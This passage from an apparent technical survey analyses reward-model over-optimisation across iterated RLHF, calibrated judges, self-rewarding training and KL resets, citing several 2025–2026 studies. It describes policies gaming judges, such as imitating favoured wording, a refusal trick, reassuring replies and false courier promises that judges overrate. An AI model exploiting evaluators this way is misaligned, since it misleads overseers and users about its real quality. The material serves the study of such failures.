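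The test is also poorly suited to release decisions because a candidate passes when the data show no clear error, so collecting fewer labels makes passing easier. A safer rule is to apply the earlier release test, with its lower confidence bound, to the corrected value, so that a candidate with too few labels is not released. If the baseline's value is also estimated from labels, detecting a true difference of 0.05 between the two policies takes about 1,570 yes-or-no labels per policy. Using the same prompts for both can reduce that number.

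The judge must also be built without the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that tuned a judge on 10 labelled cases, and the judge fitted those cases instead of human judgement in general. In another experiment, an automatic optimiser raised the judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording the judge favoured.

### Calibrated judges as training rewards

A calibrated judge can also supply the reward during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model from their own company, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without access to the reference solution. They calibrated it with two parameters and then froze it. The abstract mentions about a hundred labels, but they used 1,024 for the judge in the training runs, all on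 answers by other models.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The team also measured the evaluator error throughout the run by checking all 25,600 training answers against the answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The evaluator error therefore changed by only about 0.02, with no sign of the growing overestimate that marks over-optimisation. The judge's calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge.

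This is direct evidence that a judge can stay calibrated while a policy is optimised against it, but the conditions were mild, with one run per reward, 100 steps, and a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. The experiment does not show that calibration prevented exploitation, because the two trained policies differed by no more than the noise, even though the ordinary judge underrated answers by more than the calibrated one. GRPO is unaffected by any error that is the same for every answer to a problem.

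The judge was no longer well calibrated on harder problems. A second set of runs used only the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. On average, the judge gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy trained with the judge reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key, a gap too small to distinguish from noise with one run. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training, so its overconfidence came from the harder problems, not from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

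The judge failed similarly on programming tasks in a test that involved no training. Before calibration, only 74% of the programs it rated above 0.9 were correct, and the calibration from mathematics barely helped. A hundred labels on programs cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. An operator who moves a judge to a new kind of task should therefore collect labels for that task before training begins.

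## Drift over repeated policy and reward-model updates

A calibrated evaluator can stay accurate through 100 training steps, but a deployed assistant goes through many rounds of training. In each round, the current policy generates replies, people label some of them, the labels train a new evaluator, and the evaluator trains the next policy. A mistake in one round therefore changes the data for the next.

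### Ten small losses

Suppose each new version is guaranteed to score at most ζ = 0.02 below the version it replaces, with failure probability δ = 0.05. Over ten updates, an assistant that started at 0.50 could fall to 0.30 even if every guarantee held. The chance that at least one guarantee fails, allowing a loss of any size, is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, or 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40 if the tests are independent.

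Lowering the failure probability δ allowed for each release widens the margin only slightly. With δ = 0.005 per release, the total failure probability over ten releases is at most 0.05, and Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 scores grows from 0.012 (at δ = 0.05) to 0.016. If the releases have no planned end, the operator can give release number k the share 1/(k(k + 1)) of a total failure probability of 0.05. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1. At the hundredth release the margin is only 0.025.

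Lowering the tolerance ζ increases the amount of data needed in proportion to 1/ζ². At ζ = 0.02, the operator needs about 18,000 scores per policy for a candidate exactly as good as the baseline to pass. At ζ = 0.002, which would limit the total loss over ten releases to 0.02, the operator needs 1.8 million.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The losses add up because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If the operator instead tests every version against the original, the total loss can't exceed 0.02 as long as the tests are right. But a fixed baseline doesn't protect improvements made since then. With exact measurements and ζ = 0.02, the two tests give these results:

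| True value of successive versions | Test against the previous release | Test against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 | Accepts all | Rejects 0.46 and 0.44 |
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.49 | Rejects 0.49 | Accepts all |

An operator can require both tests, but the test against the original gets harder to run on logged data with each release. If each release makes some kind of reply 1.5 times as likely, that reply's importance ratio against the original is about 58 after ten releases. An operator who has kept a copy of the original model can avoid this problem by running it on today's prompts.

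Comparing each new version with the original also makes slow drift easier to detect. Suppose each round's new judge scores the new version of the assistant 0.02 higher than the previous one, but this overestimates the change by 0.03, so the assistant gets 0.01 worse. After ten rounds, the estimated gains add up to 0.20, but the assistant is 0.10 worse than the original. Detecting the 0.01 loss in a single round would take about 39,000 yes-or-no oracle labels per policy, compared with about 390 for the accumulated loss of 0.10.

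### Reusing one test set

These calculations assume fresh test data for every release, because results on a reused test set influence the next candidate.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer that no rule can predict better than a coin toss. The operator tries 1,000 random rules, and the best scores about 51.6% by luck. If the operator then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each case, the vote is right on about 60% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones.

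Dividing δ among the candidates doesn't fix this, because that calculation is valid for rules fixed in advance, and the vote depends on the earlier test results. After 125 random rules, the vote scores about 53.6%, but Hoeffding's margin, with δ = 0.05 divided among all 126 candidates, is only 2.1 percentage points.

Few operators would do this deliberately, but keeping whichever changes raised the test score works the same way. A customer-service assistant receives new prompts every day, so the main cost of a fresh test set is labelling it.

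### Certifying against a reference and a champion

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of baseline when updating inventory rules, which set how much stock to order. A language model writes each candidate rule as a short program. A simulator then replays past demand and calculates what the candidate would have cost, so the test needs no importance weights.

In every period, the operator names a reference policy from a set of standard rules. The champion starts as the strongest certified policy among those rules and the one in service. A candidate becomes the new champion if it passes two tests:

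- The lower confidence bound on its saving over the reference is at least ξ.
- The lower confidence bound on its saving over the champion is at least ε + ξ.

ε is the required improvement, and ξ allows for differences between past and future demand.

The rule for deployment is weaker than the rule for promotion. The system deploys the policy with the highest upper confidence bound among the policies that pass the first test, including those that failed the second. The long-run safety theorem therefore guarantees only that each deployed policy is at least as good as that period's reference. If the operator keeps the same reference, losses relative to it cannot accumulate, but a deployed policy can still be worse than the one deployed before it.

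The system divides each period's δ among all its comparisons. With six starting policies and 60 candidates, there are at most 125 comparisons, which makes the confidence intervals about 50% wider than for one. Failure probabilities still add up across periods. The theorem also requires the search to find a nearly optimal safe policy in every period. If each of 60 attempts has a 5% chance of finding one, the search fails in 4.6% of periods. Over ten periods with δ = 0.05 each, the theorem's full guarantee then holds with a probability of at least about 4%, and its safety guarantee alone with a probability of at least 50%.

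The theorem assumes that the confidence intervals remain valid even though the language model is given earlier test results before it writes the next candidate. Huang, Lin and colleagues note that independent simulation runs can keep the intervals valid when demand is stable. Replaying one fixed demand history for every candidate generally cannot, as the voting example shows.

In tests on 30 synthetic problems, the system beat the best of five classical rules in 25 cases, compared with 13 for the same language model before training. The average saving across the successful cases was 15.9%. The experiments adjusted ξ and the confidence intervals for practical reasons, so they do not test the theorem directly. The success rate on these problems peaked at 83% during training and later fell to 67%. If the team chose the training checkpoint by its results on the same problems, the 83% is probably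 too high.

These tests measure actual inventory costs in simulation. With a learned evaluator, ξ would also have to cover the growth in the evaluator's error.

### Four rounds of RLHF

When people label the latest policy's replies in each round, the new reward model can learn about exploits that the old one missed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human labellers and also measured the results. Each round had three steps:

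1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. The team trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices.
3. PPO optimised the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

The team evaluated the policies on 2,000 other instructions, with eight random seeds for nearly every method. They varied three parts of the loop:

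| Part of the loop | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward model | Latest model, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Initial policy, latest policy, or a point in between | The initial policy was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, every method of combining labels kept it positive, even at high divergence. The gap between the learned reward and the gold score also shrank, but some over-optimisation remained under every method, and most methods gained little after the third round.

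Pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as using the latest round alone, so the advantage of pooling may come from the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues connect it to the earlier finding that more labels reduce over-optimisation. The paper does not include a single round with 4,000 labels, which would have shown how much the repeated rounds contributed.

Old labels can also stop an evaluator from forgetting. Suppose a judge scores a kind of reply correctly if it appears in the judge's training data. Otherwise it gives reassuring replies 0.89 and promises of a courier in five minutes 0.90, although their true values are 0.39 and 0.20. Ordinary replies are worth 0.51, and the judge always scores them correctly. If each round moves the policy entirely to the reply with the highest score, the result depends on which labels the judge keeps:

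| Round | Latest labels only | True value | All labels pooled | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ordinary | 0.51 | Ordinary | 0.51 |
| 1 | Promises | 0.20 | Promises | 0.20 |
| 2 | Reassuring | 0.39 | Reassuring | 0.39 |
| 3 | Promises | 0.20 | Ordinary | 0.51 |
| 4 | Reassuring | 0.39 | Ordinary | 0.51 |

If the judge is trained on only the latest labels, it loses the ability to detect each exploit as soon as the policy stops using it, so the policy cycles through the same exploits indefinitely. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training on the latest labels alone still improved on the first round, so they did not see a cycle this severe.

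The pooled loop reaches a stable point, where retraining the judge on the policy's new replies changes nothing. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which such a loop converges, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO does not ensure this, because when two kinds of reply have almost the same score, a tiny change in the reward model can reverse their order and switch the policy from one to the other.

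### Restarting or continuing the policy

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the initial policy. Restarting discards any exploits the previous policy learned, but also any real progress, so the policy has to relearn everything from the new reward model each round.

Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The paper attributes this partly to falling entropy (less varied responses), which leaves less to learn from. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting and final policies improved results on average, but did not fix the runs with the worst over-optimisation.

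When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, combining several of them by taking their average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling labels. Starting from an intermediate policy also worked better.

### What a fixed labeller hides

The gold model applied the same standard in all four rounds, whereas human labellers disagree, get tired and change their minds. It also supplied both the training labels and the final measurements. Write G for the gold model's expected score under a policy. The reward model's total error is then

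S − V = (S − G) + (G − V).

Repeated labelling can reduce the first term, and the experiment measured by how much. The second term is the gold model's own error, which more labels from that model cannot reveal. If the gold model overrates polite but empty responses, each round trains the reward model to reproduce that error more closely. The refusal trick that fooled the gold judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues shows that policies can find such errors.

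Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of reward-model scores with the distribution of gold scores. The mismatch rose again at high KL divergence in every round, even where the average scores had moved closer together. A small mismatch would not prove that the two models agree, because they can give the same set of scores to different responses.

### When a model rewards itself

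Self-rewarding training removes the outside labeller. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Each round maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. With exact optimisation, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so likely responses become more likely.

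Suppose the assistant states the wrong refund deadline 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 77% after one round, 97% after two and over 99.99% after three, by which point the model is very consistent but customers almost never hear the right deadline.

The theorem is about this consistency. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of at most 1 − a. After T rounds with n samples each, the bound is of order

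[ 1 / (γ · a · √n) ] · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its own top response, so it is large when the model is unsure. The constant c is the lowest probability of a top response for any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the next. The proof assumes that both are above zero and that the model class contains the optimal model for each update.

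Repeating the update can at most halve the bound, apart from the constants and logarithms that the paper omits. Because c covers the starting model too, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the last term of the bound is never larger than the one before it. Fu and colleagues interpret the last term as showing that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, since it shrinks exponentially with T, but their definitions support a much weaker claim.

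Greater consistency improves accuracy if the model's most likely answer is usually right. Suppose there are two possible answers to each prompt, and the model gives its preferred one 60% of the time. If the preferred answer is right on 80% of prompts, training raises accuracy from 56% towards 80%. If it is right on only 20%, accuracy falls from 44% towards 20%. The model's own probabilities cannot be used to tell which case applies, and Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are not meant to match any external preference.

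### When the best responses become rare

Training can also fail when the reward is correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend. In its counterexample, the starting model writes an optimal response at least one time in six, so 26 drafts contain one with at least 99% probability. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE makes optimal responses extremely rare before their probability recovers.

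Expected reward rises throughout this decline, as in the earlier example where the policy learned a mediocre response first. If the operator wants to come within ε of the best possible reward, the optimal response's probability can become exponentially small in 1/√ε, and the number of training steps grows at least as fast. The paper calls this coverage collapse. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy pulls the policy back only after the optimal response has become very rare.

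Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round then makes a small, stable improvement, and the improvements accumulate. If every round is solved exactly, the gap to the best possible reward after t rounds is at most

β · ln(C) / t,

where C is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability of an optimal response. With C = 6 and β = 1, a gap of 0.01 takes at most 180 rounds.

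Real training solves each round only approximately. The theorem for this case allows 249 rounds in the same example, but each round's result must be within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of the exact solution. Under that condition, on roughly 80% of prompts, every version writes an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. The paper notes that many training recipes take only one to four gradient steps before the next reset, and it suggests solving each round more fully.

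The complete guarantees, including those on the number of training steps, cover models trained by adjusting weights on fixed features, with a reward linear in the same features. They treat each response as a single action and assume that the observed reward is the one worth maximising.

### When a reset removes the anchor

With exact optimisation, t rounds with reference resets give the same policy as one round with the original reference and a penalty t times weaker. A penalty that is strong in every round can therefore have almost no effect over the whole series.

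In the example where the judge overrates reassuring replies by 0.5, training with β = 0.5 and a reset after each round gives:

| Rounds | Reassuring replies | Judge score | True value | KL from previous version | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
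| 10 | 99.5% | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 2.26 |

Each round moves the policy by at most 0.07 in KL divergence, so each update looks safe. Without resets, the share of reassuring replies would stay at 19% no matter how long training continued.

Resetting the reference policy helps when the reward is reliable and the old reference limits real improvement. When the evaluator is unreliable, the old reference may be the only thing limiting exploitation. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, continuing from the latest policy also moved the reference and gave the worst results, which is consistent with this. But their penalty was far weaker than the theory recommends, so the experiments did not test the method of Huang, Jiang and colleagues.

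An operator can reset the reference for training and still cap the KL divergence from the original policy. In the example, a cap of 0.5 would end training before the third round ends, at a true value of about 0.45. The cap would also limit real improvement, so the operator should raise it when oracle labels show the latest policy is better than the original.
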